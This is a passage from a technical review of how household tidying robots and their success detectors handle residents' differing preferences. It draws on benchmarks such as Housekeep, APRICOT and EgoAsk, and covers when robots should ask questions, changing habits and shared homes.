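Housekeep's results allow a rough estimate of how common these errors would be. Suppose the resident judges placements like an annotator drawn at random. The chance that the resident accepts object *o* in receptacle *r* is then *c*(*o*, *r*), the share of annotators who called that placement correct. The average of these values is the expected share of objects the resident accepts, which is the same as Soft Object Success.

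The oracle robot in the study by Kant and colleagues places every object where the majority wants it, and its Soft Object Success is 0.65 (0.64 for new categories of object). So a robot with a perfect majority score would please this resident on about 65% of objects, or 2.6 of the four it has to move in an average episode. If the resident's tastes for different objects are independent, the chance of pleasing them on all four is

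0.65⁴ ≈ 0.18.

In more than four out of five perfectly scored rooms, the resident would want to move at least one thing back. The 18% chance of pleasing the resident on everything assumes four objects with a 0.65 chance each. It is slightly too high, because people agree more about some objects than others. Chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 also average 0.65, but the chance of pleasing the resident on all four objects is then 17%.

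These figures are for the oracle, and a robot with a perfect score could do worse. A placement needs only six votes out of ten to count as correct, so a robot could get a perfect score with placements that each suit this resident only 60% of the time. All four placements would then be right in only 13% of rooms.

A detector that used Housekeep's labels and identified every object and location correctly would therefore pass all of the oracle's placements and be wrong about roughly 35% of them. By the earlier estimate for the language-model robot, about three in ten annotators approved of the average placement that Housekeep failed, so about 30% of the detector's failure reports would also be wrong.

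The assumption that the resident resembles a random annotator could be wrong in either direction. Some annotators probably clicked carelessly, so some of the disapproval is noise, and real residents might accept more than 65%. A resident who can't reach the wall cupboards would presumably accept less.

### A majority arrangement that nobody wants

The 18% figure assumes that tastes are independent, which is unlikely, but the 65% figure does not, because an average is the same however the disagreements are distributed. A left-handed person, for example, may want the fork, the knife and the cup all on different sides from most people. Collaborative filtering relies on such links to make personal predictions, such as using a person's answers about oats and honey to predict where they want the rice.

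If people who reject one of the majority's placements also tend to reject the others, more than 18% of people would accept the whole room. In the extreme case, the same 35% would reject all four placements and the other 65% would accept them all.

But tastes can also be linked in a way that makes the majority's arrangement do worse. Suppose three people each want one thing within easy reach on the counter and everything else in the cupboard:

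| | Mugs | Tea | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Counter | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| Second person | Cupboard | Counter | Cupboard |
| Third person | Cupboard | Cupboard | Counter |
| Majority | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard |

Suppose three people each want a different one of three objects on the counter and the other two in the cupboard. For each object, two of the three people prefer the cupboard, so a kitchen arranged by majority preference has a bare counter, which none of them wants. Under Housekeep's scoring, that kitchen would be a complete success. A kitchen arranged the way any one of them wants would have only two of the three objects counted as correctly placed, and its Episode Success would be 0.

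The votes don't reveal this. The table below shows three ways in which a third of people could reject the cupboard for each object:

| Who rejects the cupboard | Average share of objects a person accepts | Share of people who accept the whole kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| A different third of people for each object | 67% | 0% |
| A random third, independently for each object | 67% | 30% |
| The same third for every object | 67% | 67% |

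For Housekeep's four objects, the corresponding range is 0% to 65%, and the figure is 18% if tastes are independent. Successes were clustered in Housekeep's results, but this doesn't narrow the range, because the clustering came from the robot's failures to find things, not from people's tastes.

A better test would use people who had all arranged the same whole room. Fashae and colleagues have such data for 63 people. Someone could find the most popular place for each object, then count the participants who chose that place for every object. This would show whether anyone chose the most popular arrangement in full, but it would understate how many people would accept it, because participants had to name one place per object even if they would have accepted several.

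### What vision-language detectors score against

Housekeep's standard is at least written down, so a resident could look up why the bananas in the fridge were marked as misplaced. A vision-language detector may not have a written standard for where things go. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested models that take a video of a robot's attempt and score its final state from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed. A 4 means the result misses a single minor requirement, and a 5 means it "fully satisfies the task as described".

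Pills in the bathroom cabinet deserve a 5 if the task is "put the pills in the bathroom cabinet", but at most a 3 if the task is "put the pills on the kitchen counter", because the main spatial requirement is not met. "Tidy up" contains no requirement about pills, so the model has to fall back on an average norm.

Lee and colleagues used a language model to check every example in their benchmark and reject any task that didn't refer to an object or relation visible in the video. A bare "tidy up" would probably have failed this check. The check was sensible for their purpose, since a human can't verify a score for a task with no definite goal, but it means that good results on the benchmark are no evidence that a model can grade tidying.

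The models made plenty of mistakes even with definite goals. The best of the 22 that Lee and colleagues tested, their own RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was off by 0.91. The Gemini model gave one robot 5 out of 5 for opening a drawer that was still closed, and another 2 out of 5 when the drawer was open. Lee and colleagues then used the scores as rewards to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The table shows its success rate over 20 trials:

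| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

A robot thus learns much less from a judge that misreads the scene. But learning well is useful only if the judge rewards the right thing. If the human in the last row had rewarded the arm for putting Ana's pills in the cabinet, the arm would presumably have learned to do that very well too.

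Detectors have improved since then, at least on robots like those in their training data. Chen's RoboJev reached 95.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) on a type of robot it had trained on, and 78.2% on robots and laboratories it had not trained on. Chen also had one person label 200 clips from public datasets. That person found 65 too ambiguous to call a success or a failure, and Chen left these out of the accuracy figures. The clip of the robot putting Ana's pills away would probably have been kept. Everything in it is easy to see, so a labeller who keeps medicine in the bathroom would call it a clear success.

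Better perception can even make a detector worse for Ana. *OSCAR* (2026) introduces a model that generates videos of robots, and uses GPT-5 to judge success from the instruction and 32 frames. In a check on 100 real clips, GPT-5 passed 5 of the 50 failures and failed 17 of the 50 successes. Suppose GPT-5 made perceptual errors at the same rates while applying the norm that pills belong in the cabinet. It would fail pills in the cabinet by mistake about a third of the time, which would be the right verdict for Ana. With perfect perception, it would pass them every time.

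### Giving the detector the resident's rules

Adding the resident's rules to the task description may not solve the problem. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) found that models don't always follow such instructions. They tested ten vision-language models on 8,707 computer-generated household scenes, each with a list of possible robot actions. In one scene, the robot is filling bins for donation or disposal while the owner has stopped to look through a box of mementos.

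Han, Kim and Jo first asked the models to choose the most appropriate action. The models' choices tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their original choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted. Random guessing would have achieved about 20%.

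The models did poorly partly because they didn't recognise which value an action served. But even when they recognised it, their accuracy in the conflicting cases was only 16% to 29%. After Han, Kim and Jo trained one of the smallest models on part of the data, its accuracy on conflicting cases in new scenes rose from 18% to 78%.

*Robot Values* suggests that adding one sentence of instruction may not fix a detector. TidyBot's language model had a similar problem when it received a resident's examples and still put the black socks in the drawer. But the models in *Robot Values* were choosing actions, not judging finished rooms, and most had only two to eight billion parameters. "Put privacy first" also needs much more interpretation than "the pills belong on the kitchen counter", and a large current model would probably follow the instruction about the pills most of the time.

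The wording of the rule may matter too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) keeps a robot's attempt fixed and rewords the goal without changing its meaning. Some models' scores changed so much that identical behaviour looked like a success under one wording and a failure under another. A resident who says the pills "live by the kettle" might therefore get a different verdict from one who says they "go on the counter next to the kettle".

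There seems to be no published test in which the same detector judges the same tidied rooms with and without a resident's rules. Several studies come close:

- *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a simulated judge that receives a list of the user's preferences and a text description of the final state. It marks each preference as satisfied, violated or inapplicable. A tidying detector could work in the same way, but it would have to get the final state from a camera.
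- Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, score task success and preference satisfaction separately. For example, a robot can succeed at putting a mug on the table while ignoring the user's wish to protect the surface with a coaster. The benchmark tests robots, and its preferences never change the goal of the task. In tidying, the preference often is the goal.
- *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) compares planners that have to infer a user's preference with planners that are told it. Every model planned markedly better when told.

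The nearest thing to a direct test is *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which contains 2,830 pairs of written answers to questions. Both answers in a pair are good in general, but only one covers what a particular user cares about. Without any information about the user, the best model chose the right answer at most 76% of the time in any subject area. People who rated how well the answers met the user's criteria gave the right ones about 4.9 out of 5 on average and the wrong ones about 1.5.

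The ratings came from people, so they don't show how well a model would judge with the same criteria. The gap between them is also partly due to the test's design, because a language model wrote each wrong answer specifically to avoid the user's criteria. The models' 76% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, which Ma and colleagues attribute to what one user wants overlapping with what people want in general. Average norms help with tidying for the same reason. Ma and colleagues found that adding raw records of a user's past questions made standard judges less accurate. A detector might likewise do better with a short list of Ana's rules than with a month of photos of her kitchen.

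Lee and colleagues create failures for training by keeping a video of a successful attempt and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a complete failure if the task was to clean the pot. Researchers could easily build a similar test for tidying by pairing a video of pills going into a cabinet with Ana's rules, then with Ben's, and then with no rules. A good detector would label the first a failure and the second a success. Its label for the third would show which norm the model uses by default.

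### Why a stronger model is not enough

A larger model would be no better at telling Ana's flat from Ben's, because it would still receive the same pictures and the same instruction for both.

The same reasoning limits accuracy for larger groups. Suppose a detector has exact data on how popular every placement is but no information specific to the resident. If a share *c* of people accept a placement, passing it is right for a share *c* of residents and failing it is right for the other 1 − *c*. The detector's accuracy on that placement can't exceed the larger of the two, so with *c* = 0.65 the limit is 65%, however capable the model is. A detector that returns a probability can at least report 0.65 instead of a confident yes.

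Real flats are never identical, and a stronger model could make better use of their differences. A weekly pill organiser next to the kettle, with today's compartment open, suggests that someone takes their pills there, and a step stool in front of the wall cupboards suggests that someone has trouble reaching them. The limit of 65% applies only when the pictures contain no such clues, or when the robot has already removed them. For example, if the robot has put the pill organiser in the cabinet, a detector that sees only the final state can't see where it was before, which was the best evidence of where it belongs.

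In TidyBot's benchmark, a language model that relied on its own norm instead of the resident's preferences chose the right receptacle for 45.6% of new objects. If a robot put every object where the resident wanted it, a detector that accepted only this model's choices would report a false failure for the other 54.4%. If the robot followed the model's choices instead, the detector would pass every object, even though 54.4% would be in the wrong place. A current model would probably choose better than one from 2023, but it still couldn't know that this resident sorts shirts by colour.

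### The case for averages

When a robot knows nothing about the resident, its best single guess is the most popular place, the receptacle *r* with the highest *c*(*o*, *r*), because *c*(*o*, *r*) is the chance that the resident accepts *r*. If both errors are equally bad, a majority vote is also the best rule for a detector that knows nothing about the resident, because it always chooses the verdict that is right for more people.

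The errors are often not equally bad. Let *F* be the cost of a false success and *G* the cost of a false failure. Passing the placement has an expected cost of (1 − *c*)*F*, and failing it has an expected cost of *cG*. Passing is therefore better only if

*c* > *F* / (*F* + *G*).

If wrongly passing a placement is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the right cut-off is Housekeep's 0.5. If hiding someone's medicine is four times as bad as sending the robot back unnecessarily, the detector should pass a placement only if more than 80% of people would accept it.

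Combining the best guess for each object doesn't always produce the best guess for the room. In the example with the mugs, tea and sugar, putting each object where most people keep it gets two of the three right for everyone but all three right for nobody. Copying the second person's kitchen gets only 56% of objects right on average, but it suits one person in three perfectly. Which is better depends on whether a resident would rather have one object misplaced for certain or take a greater risk of several. To avoid a room nobody would choose, a robot should copy a typical whole arrangement instead of combining separate votes. NeatNet's results support this, since residents rated the most likely table setting far above one built from the average position of each object.

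Average norms are also good at ruling out placements that almost nobody accepts. If 2% of people would accept drain cleaner next to the bread, a detector that always marks this placement as wrong will be mistaken for one resident in fifty, and the mistake will usually do little harm. Fashae and colleagues suggested using common sense as a filter in this way. Such a filter would not reject Ana's pills in the kitchen, since plenty of people keep medicine there.

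### When personalizing pays

The object-search study by Li and colleagues has the most detailed evidence on when an average is good enough. Their simulated robot looks for a lost object by searching rooms in order of likelihood. Once it reaches the right room, it checks near the five things most likely to be beside the object. Its score, where lower is better, is the number of rooms visited plus half a point for each of the five guesses that was wrong.

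Li and colleagues compared predictions from the population's habits with predictions that also used the resident's personality. They also tested the mixture described earlier, which relies more on the population for objects with more fixed places. The last two columns show how much each method reduced the search cost compared with using the population alone:

| Objects | Right room, population | Right room, personality | Cost reduction, personality | Cost reduction, mixture |
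|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most fixed (such as toothbrushes) | 78.4% | 78.0% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| In between (such as mugs) | 52.1% | 54.3% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Least fixed (such as phones) | 47.8% | 61.0% | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Personality made no real difference to finding the right room for a toothbrush but improved accuracy by 13 percentage points for the objects whose locations varied most. Across all objects, the mixture reduced the cost by 7.8%, compared with 7.3% for personality alone, so deciding when to personalize was only slightly better than always doing so. The simulated residents' movements came from the same personality profiles, so the gains may be smaller for real people.

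Li and colleagues' results support the idea that a robot should personalize where people's habits vary. They are less helpful for deciding when a detector can rely on the average, because errors have different consequences in search and detection. After an error, a search robot looks in another room, whereas a detector's error may send the robot to move something its owner put there deliberately.

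The mixture can also rely on the population's answer when it shouldn't. Li and colleagues treat a high rating for how fixed an object's place is as a sign that people share the same place, which is reasonable for toothbrushes. But an object can have a fixed place in every home and still be kept in a different place in each. Ana always keeps her pills on the counter and Ben always keeps his in the cabinet, so both would give their pills the highest rating. The mixture would then rely entirely on the population's answer, even though Ana and Ben completely disagree. Agreement between people, which Housekeep's votes measure, would be a better guide for a detector.

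## Asking residents, shared homes and changing habits

Ana could tell the robot in one sentence where her pills go. But answering questions about every object would be about as tiresome as writing out the whole list of targets, so most research on asking tries to use only a few well-chosen questions.

### How APRICOT chooses a question

APRICOT, the system by Wang and colleagues, puts groceries in a fridge. A resident first does this twice, and a vision-language model turns pictures from before and after into text. The system then works as follows:

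1. A language model writes five candidate preferences that all fit both demonstrations. Each starts with a probability of 1/5.
2. A planner works out where the new groceries would go under each candidate, which gives five plans.
3. If one of the plans would do well enough across the candidates, the system uses it.
4. Otherwise, it asks the resident a yes-or-no question, updates the probabilities and returns to step 3.

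The language model writes 20 possible questions in advance, two for each pair of candidate preferences, and estimates how a resident with each preference would answer them. The system picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. If the answers are predictable, it would choose a question that separates two of the five candidates from the other three, which provides 0.97 bits of information, over one that separates a single candidate from the other four, which provides 0.72 bits.

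A plan's disadvantage under a candidate is how much smaller its share of correct placements is than the best plan's. The system averages each plan's disadvantages, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, and stops asking once some plan's average is 0.07 or less. Suppose the robot has six items to put away and five equally likely candidates, and a plan suits four of them perfectly but misplaces two items under the fifth. Its average disadvantage is 1/5 × 2/6 ≈ 0.067, so the robot goes ahead without asking. If the fifth candidate differed from the others on three items, the average would be 0.10, and the robot would ask.

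Wang and colleagues ran 100 test cases with six items each, using a language model to play the resident:

| Method | Correct preference | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |
| Language model asks questions to choose among candidates | 43% | About 4.0 |
| Language model runs the whole conversation | 39% | About 7.7 |
| Summary of the demonstrations, no questions | 35% | 0 |

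The 58% figure is a stricter measure than placement accuracy, because a preference counts as correct only if the plan puts every item in an acceptable place. A robot that placed each item correctly 91.3% of the time, with independent errors, would also get all six items right 58% of the time. The version that asks no questions scored 0.53 on PARSEC, but that figure is for individual objects.

In 11 of the 42 failures, the true preference was not among the five candidates. Asking questions could not have fixed this, since it only helps to choose among candidates. In eight cases, the resident and the model classified foods differently, for example tomatoes as vegetables or as fruit. In nine more, the simulated resident gave a wrong answer about its own preference. Wang and colleagues also found that asking more questions lowered accuracy for the more complicated preferences, which they attribute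 to such mistakes. Real residents would presumably know their own preferences better, but they can also misunderstand a question.

APRICOT also has to fit everything into the fridge. A language model first proposes a shelf for each item, and a search program then looks for free spots there. If something doesn't fit, the language model revises the plan. In one trial, the first plan put a pineapple and a red pepper in the same part of the bottom shelf, which had room for only one of them. The revised plan moved the pepper to the top shelf, which the user's preference also allowed.

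In the hardest trials with a real fridge, the planner found a free spot for 96% of the items and satisfied the preference for 89%. These figures are based on the preference APRICOT inferred, so they would be just as high if it had inferred the wrong one. The individual results show that it inferred the right preference in six of nine real scenarios, although the paper gives the average as 56%. In two of the three failures, it had asked no questions.

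### When to ask

A robot should ask when the expected cost of a wrong placement exceeds the cost of an interruption. Let *p* be the probability that its best guess is right, *L* the cost to the resident if it is wrong, and *Q* the cost of a question. If the answer will settle the matter, the robot should ask when

(1 − *p*) · *L* > *Q*.

Suppose a resident needs half a minute to answer a question from the robot. The robot's guess about where Ana's pills go has an 80% chance of being right, and a mistake would leave her searching for 20 minutes. Guessing would take 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes of her time on average, so the robot should ask. Its guess about where a throw pillow goes has only a 60% chance of being right, but she could move the pillow back in 15 seconds. Guessing would then take 0.4 × 15 = 6 seconds of her time on average, so the robot should guess, even though it is more likely to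 be wrong about the pillow than about the pills.

APOLLO's confidence rule doesn't account for this difference in stakes, because it depends only on how close the two best options are. APRICOT's stopping rule doesn't either, because it counts misplaced items, so a misplaced insulin pen would count the same as a misplaced lemon.

The formula needs adjusting if the robot can reuse the answer. Suppose that without asking, it would make the same guess about the pillow every day for a month, and Ana would silently put the pillow back each time the guess was wrong. The expected loss then rises to three minutes, so one question is worthwhile. Answers can also mislead. If the robot gets the right placement from an answer only with probability *q*, it should ask when (*q* − *p*) · *L* > *Q*. With *q* = 0.75, the robot would be more likely to misplace the pills after asking than after guessing.

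### Teaching through smart glasses

The figures above are invented, but *EgoAsk*, a study from September 2026, gives some idea of how people feel about being questioned. Its system lets a resident teach a robot while doing other things, by wearing smart glasses that share their view with the robot.

When the resident handles a cup, for example, a language model identifies chores in which the robot might use it and personal information that would affect them, such as who owns the cup, what they drink from it and whether others may use it. The system drops any information it already has. It scores each missing piece from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the resident is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness in later chores, then multiplies the two scores. It asks about the piece with the highest product, or waits if every product is zero.

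Eighteen people tried three ways of teaching the robot in a laboratory arranged like a home. They put away five objects each time and rated the experience on scales from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more of a burden:

| | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
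| Having to recall how they handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Questions from the robot made it easier for people to know what to teach, but didn't reduce their overall workload. Questions during tidying left people with less to remember. They may also have interrupted people more, though the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.096 across the three conditions). Most people still preferred being asked during tidying. One participant wanted questions about items whose places vary but not about those with a fixed place, which is similar to how Li and colleagues decide when to personalize.

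Another participant complained about the robot's confirmation that it had remembered an answer: "What did you remember? I don't know what you remembered." A robot could fix this by repeating the rule it has stored, such as "your pills stay on the kitchen counter", and letting the resident correct it. Participants also wanted to be able to pause the questions and keep their data off company servers.

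The participants were 19 to 33 years old and taught the robot about objects that the experimenter had given them. The study shows that people will put up with questions, but it doesn't show that their answers produce an accurate standard, because it didn't measure whether the robot learned the right things.

### Scoring a room against a stated preference

*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) combines two ways of judging whether a room satisfies a stated preference. Its benchmark has 15 household activities in 22 scenes, and each type of task comes with a preference. When tidying a table, for example, everything should lie flat and nothing should be stacked. Participants rate a picture of the result from 0 to 10 according to the preference, and a program scores features chosen to match it. The preference score is the average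 of the two.

This is close to what a success detector would have to do. Combining the two scores makes sense because people notice things that nobody programmed, while a program applies the same measure every time. But the average hides disagreement, since a table that gets 10 from the participants and 2 from the program scores 6, the same as one that gets 6 from both. In the first case, either the participants or the program probably missed something, so reporting both scores would be useful. The participants were also applying a preference that wasn't their own, like the people who judged TidyBot's placements.

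The robot planner in the study learns from direct instructions and from changes that people make to an arrangement. Li, Jiao and colleagues compared it with a version that had no instructions for learning preferences:

| Objects on the table | Measure | With preference learning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and cylinders | Similarity of learned and true preference | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Boxes and cylinders | Score for applying the preference | 85.5 | 66.7 |
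| Everyday items | Similarity of learned and true preference | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Everyday items | Score for applying the preference | 93.3 | 89.0 |

With everyday items, the version without preference learning described the preference badly but still scored 89.0 for applying it, probably because the language model's usual way of arranging such items already suited the preference fairly well. A high score for the finished table is therefore weak evidence that a robot has understood what someone wants, unless that person wants something unusual.

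### A new habit or a one-off mess

A robot that learns from what people move can easily learn the wrong preference. If Ana's mug is on her desk this morning, she may want it there from now on, or she may not have put it away.

The simplest clue is repetition. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, use it in an assistant that switches lamps, heaters and other devices on and off. To predict what a user wants, the assistant looks up similar past requests and gives each the weight

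*s*³ · *e*^(−0.1*d*),

where *s* is its similarity to the new request and *d* is its age in days. A request from a week ago counts about half as much as one from today. If a robot used the same weights for a long record of daily sightings of Ana's mug, and the mug moved from the shelf to the desk, the desk's share of the total weight after *n* days would be 1 − *e*^(−0.1*n*). That is 10% after one day, 26% after three and 50% after seven. A single messy morning would hardly matter, but a new habit would take over after a week.

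In scripted tests, AdaHome returned to the old preference after a temporary change 80% of the time. It adopted every lasting change, after 2.6 requests on average. A comparison system that added past preferences to the language model's prompt returned to the old preference 10% of the time and adopted 30% of lasting changes. The tests covered only devices with two states, so they provide no direct evidence about objects with dozens of possible places.

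Some changes last longer than a week but are still temporary. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated homes in which a resident falls ill on day 14, recovers on day 24 and falls ill again on day 32. During the illness, a glass that is usually in the kitchen may be on the nightstand. The robot has to find objects, and nobody tells it about the illness. The table shows how many percentage points its rate of choosing the right room first fell on the first day of each illness, for objects that changed rooms:

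| What the robot's memory contains | First illness | Second illness |
|---|---|---|
| Every room where it has seen the object, latest first | 59 | 31 |
| Past sightings, read by a language model | 47 | 25 |
| Past sightings and the model's own notes | 57 | 29 |
| The model's own notes only | 51 | 48 |

Robots that kept the sightings did better during the second illness, while the robot with only notes barely improved. This comparison used only three simulated homes, so its exact numbers mean little. A month into a separate run with ten homes, the language models had 426 notes that placed an object where it went during the illness, and none mentioned that anyone had been ill. Many included the word "always" or a time of day. When Wang and Srivastava told a model about the illness in advance, it predicted the objects' rooms well, but later updates dropped the explanation in seven of eight runs.

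The robot in that study needed to know where the glass was, whereas a tidying robot needs to know where the resident wants it. A sick person may leave a glass by the bed because they want it there or just because they are too tired to take it back, and the robot would see the same thing either way. The resident's behavior after the robot has tidied is much better evidence. If Ana fetches her pills from the cabinet and puts them back on the counter, she has rejected the robot's placement.

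An object can also move without any change in what the resident wants. In one of APRICOT's trials, the user wanted all the drinks together and moved them to the other side of the shelf while the robot was working. The robot put the remaining drinks there too. A detector that had stored "drinks go on the left" would have reported a failure.

If these clues don't show whether a change is temporary or permanent, the robot can ask. *EgoAsk* recommends asking when an answer could describe either one occasion or a lasting habit.

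### How agents use remembered preferences

Storing a preference doesn't guarantee that a robot will follow it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tested this with language models that controlled a simulated robot. The robot first did a task with full instructions, including what the user calls it, such as "my remote work setup". Later, it had to do the same task when the user mentioned only the name. Some tasks combined two such memories. The table shows how often the robot completed the whole task:

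| Model | Full instructions | One memory needed | Two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

The memories given to the models always included the necessary ones, so missing memories can't explain their failures. The models were good at remembering which object was someone's favourite cup but much worse at routines that involved several objects and places. They often relied on common sense instead. One put toys on the table in the TV room, though it had a memory of the user wanting them on the bench. Giving the models more memories to look through made this worse. All the models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

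The models improved substantially when they also had a separate, organized profile of the user's personal objects and routines. This seems to conflict with Wang and Srivastava's finding that written notes added nothing measurable to a record of sightings. The results probably differ because the profile contained things the user had said outright, while the notes contained a model's guesses about a routine that kept changing. A robot could keep a short list of what residents have told it alongside a full record of what it has seen, rather than replacing that record with a summary.

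### When residents disagree

Suppose Ana and Ben move in together and take the same pills. Their bottles are identical, but Ana's belongs on the counter and Ben's belongs in the cabinet. A detector has to identify whose bottle it is.

*Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that infers who owns an object from the residents' roles and occupations and from a log of who has used it. A language model scores each resident separately, so an object can have several owners. The log helps distinguish owning from borrowing, as when a child uses a parent's computer. The system then forms a set of plausible owners and asks a question only when the set is too large. In a simulated home, it identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of objects. Part of that accuracy comes from asking people, so it doesn't show how well the system infers ownership without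 asking.

Once the robot knows who owns an object, a natural rule is to let the owner decide, so the final place *a*(*o*) is correct if it is in the owner's set *P*(*o*). For shared objects, the robot can look for a place that both residents accept. If Ana would keep the sugar on the counter or in the cupboard, and Ben would keep it in the cupboard or a drawer, it should go in the cupboard. If no place suits both, a detector should report a disagreement, because reporting success or failure would favor one resident's preferences over the other's.

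Another option is to let each person decide where things go in their own bedroom or study. This doesn't help with kitchens and living rooms, and participants in the study by Fashae and colleagues agreed least about the living room. None of the tidying benchmarks described above includes two residents who disagree about the same home, so there are no figures on how well either rule works.

The evidence is thin beyond tidying as well. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe robots that decide between several users' competing preferences as largely unexplored. In their own method, each option has a starting strength between 0 and 1, and reasons for or against it raise or lower that strength. Let *E* be the total strength of the reasons for an option minus the total strength of the reasons against it. An option with starting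 strength *t* ends up with

*t* + (1 − *t*) · *E*²/(1 + *E*²) if *E* is positive, and *t* − *t* · *E*²/(1 + *E*²) otherwise.

Suppose both places for Ana's pills start at 0.5. Ana's reason for the counter, that she would otherwise forget them, has a strength of 0.9. Ben's wish for a clear counter has a strength of 0.4 and supports the cabinet. If the robot sees a small child in the kitchen, that adds a reason of 0.8 for the cabinet. Each reason for one place counts against the other:

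| | Counter | Cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ana and Ben at home | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Small child in the kitchen | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The method makes it easy to explain why the pills moved, and the result can change back when the child leaves. But someone has to choose the numbers. If Ben's wish had been set at 0.9 and Ana's reason at 0.4, the pills would have gone in the cabinet even without the child. Civit and colleagues demonstrate the method in a case study of a caregiver and a person receiving care. Those two may well disagree about medicine, and a family member or care company that sets the numbers could overrule the person who takes the medicine.

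*COMMET* (2025) gives more authority to one person. It treats another person's attempt to command the robot during a task as one type of conflict, which a language model resolves according to the user's preferences, based on five earlier cases. This works if the things being moved belong to the user. But if Ben tells the robot to tidy the kitchen and it puts Ana's pills in the cabinet, a detector that uses only Ben's preferences will report a success.
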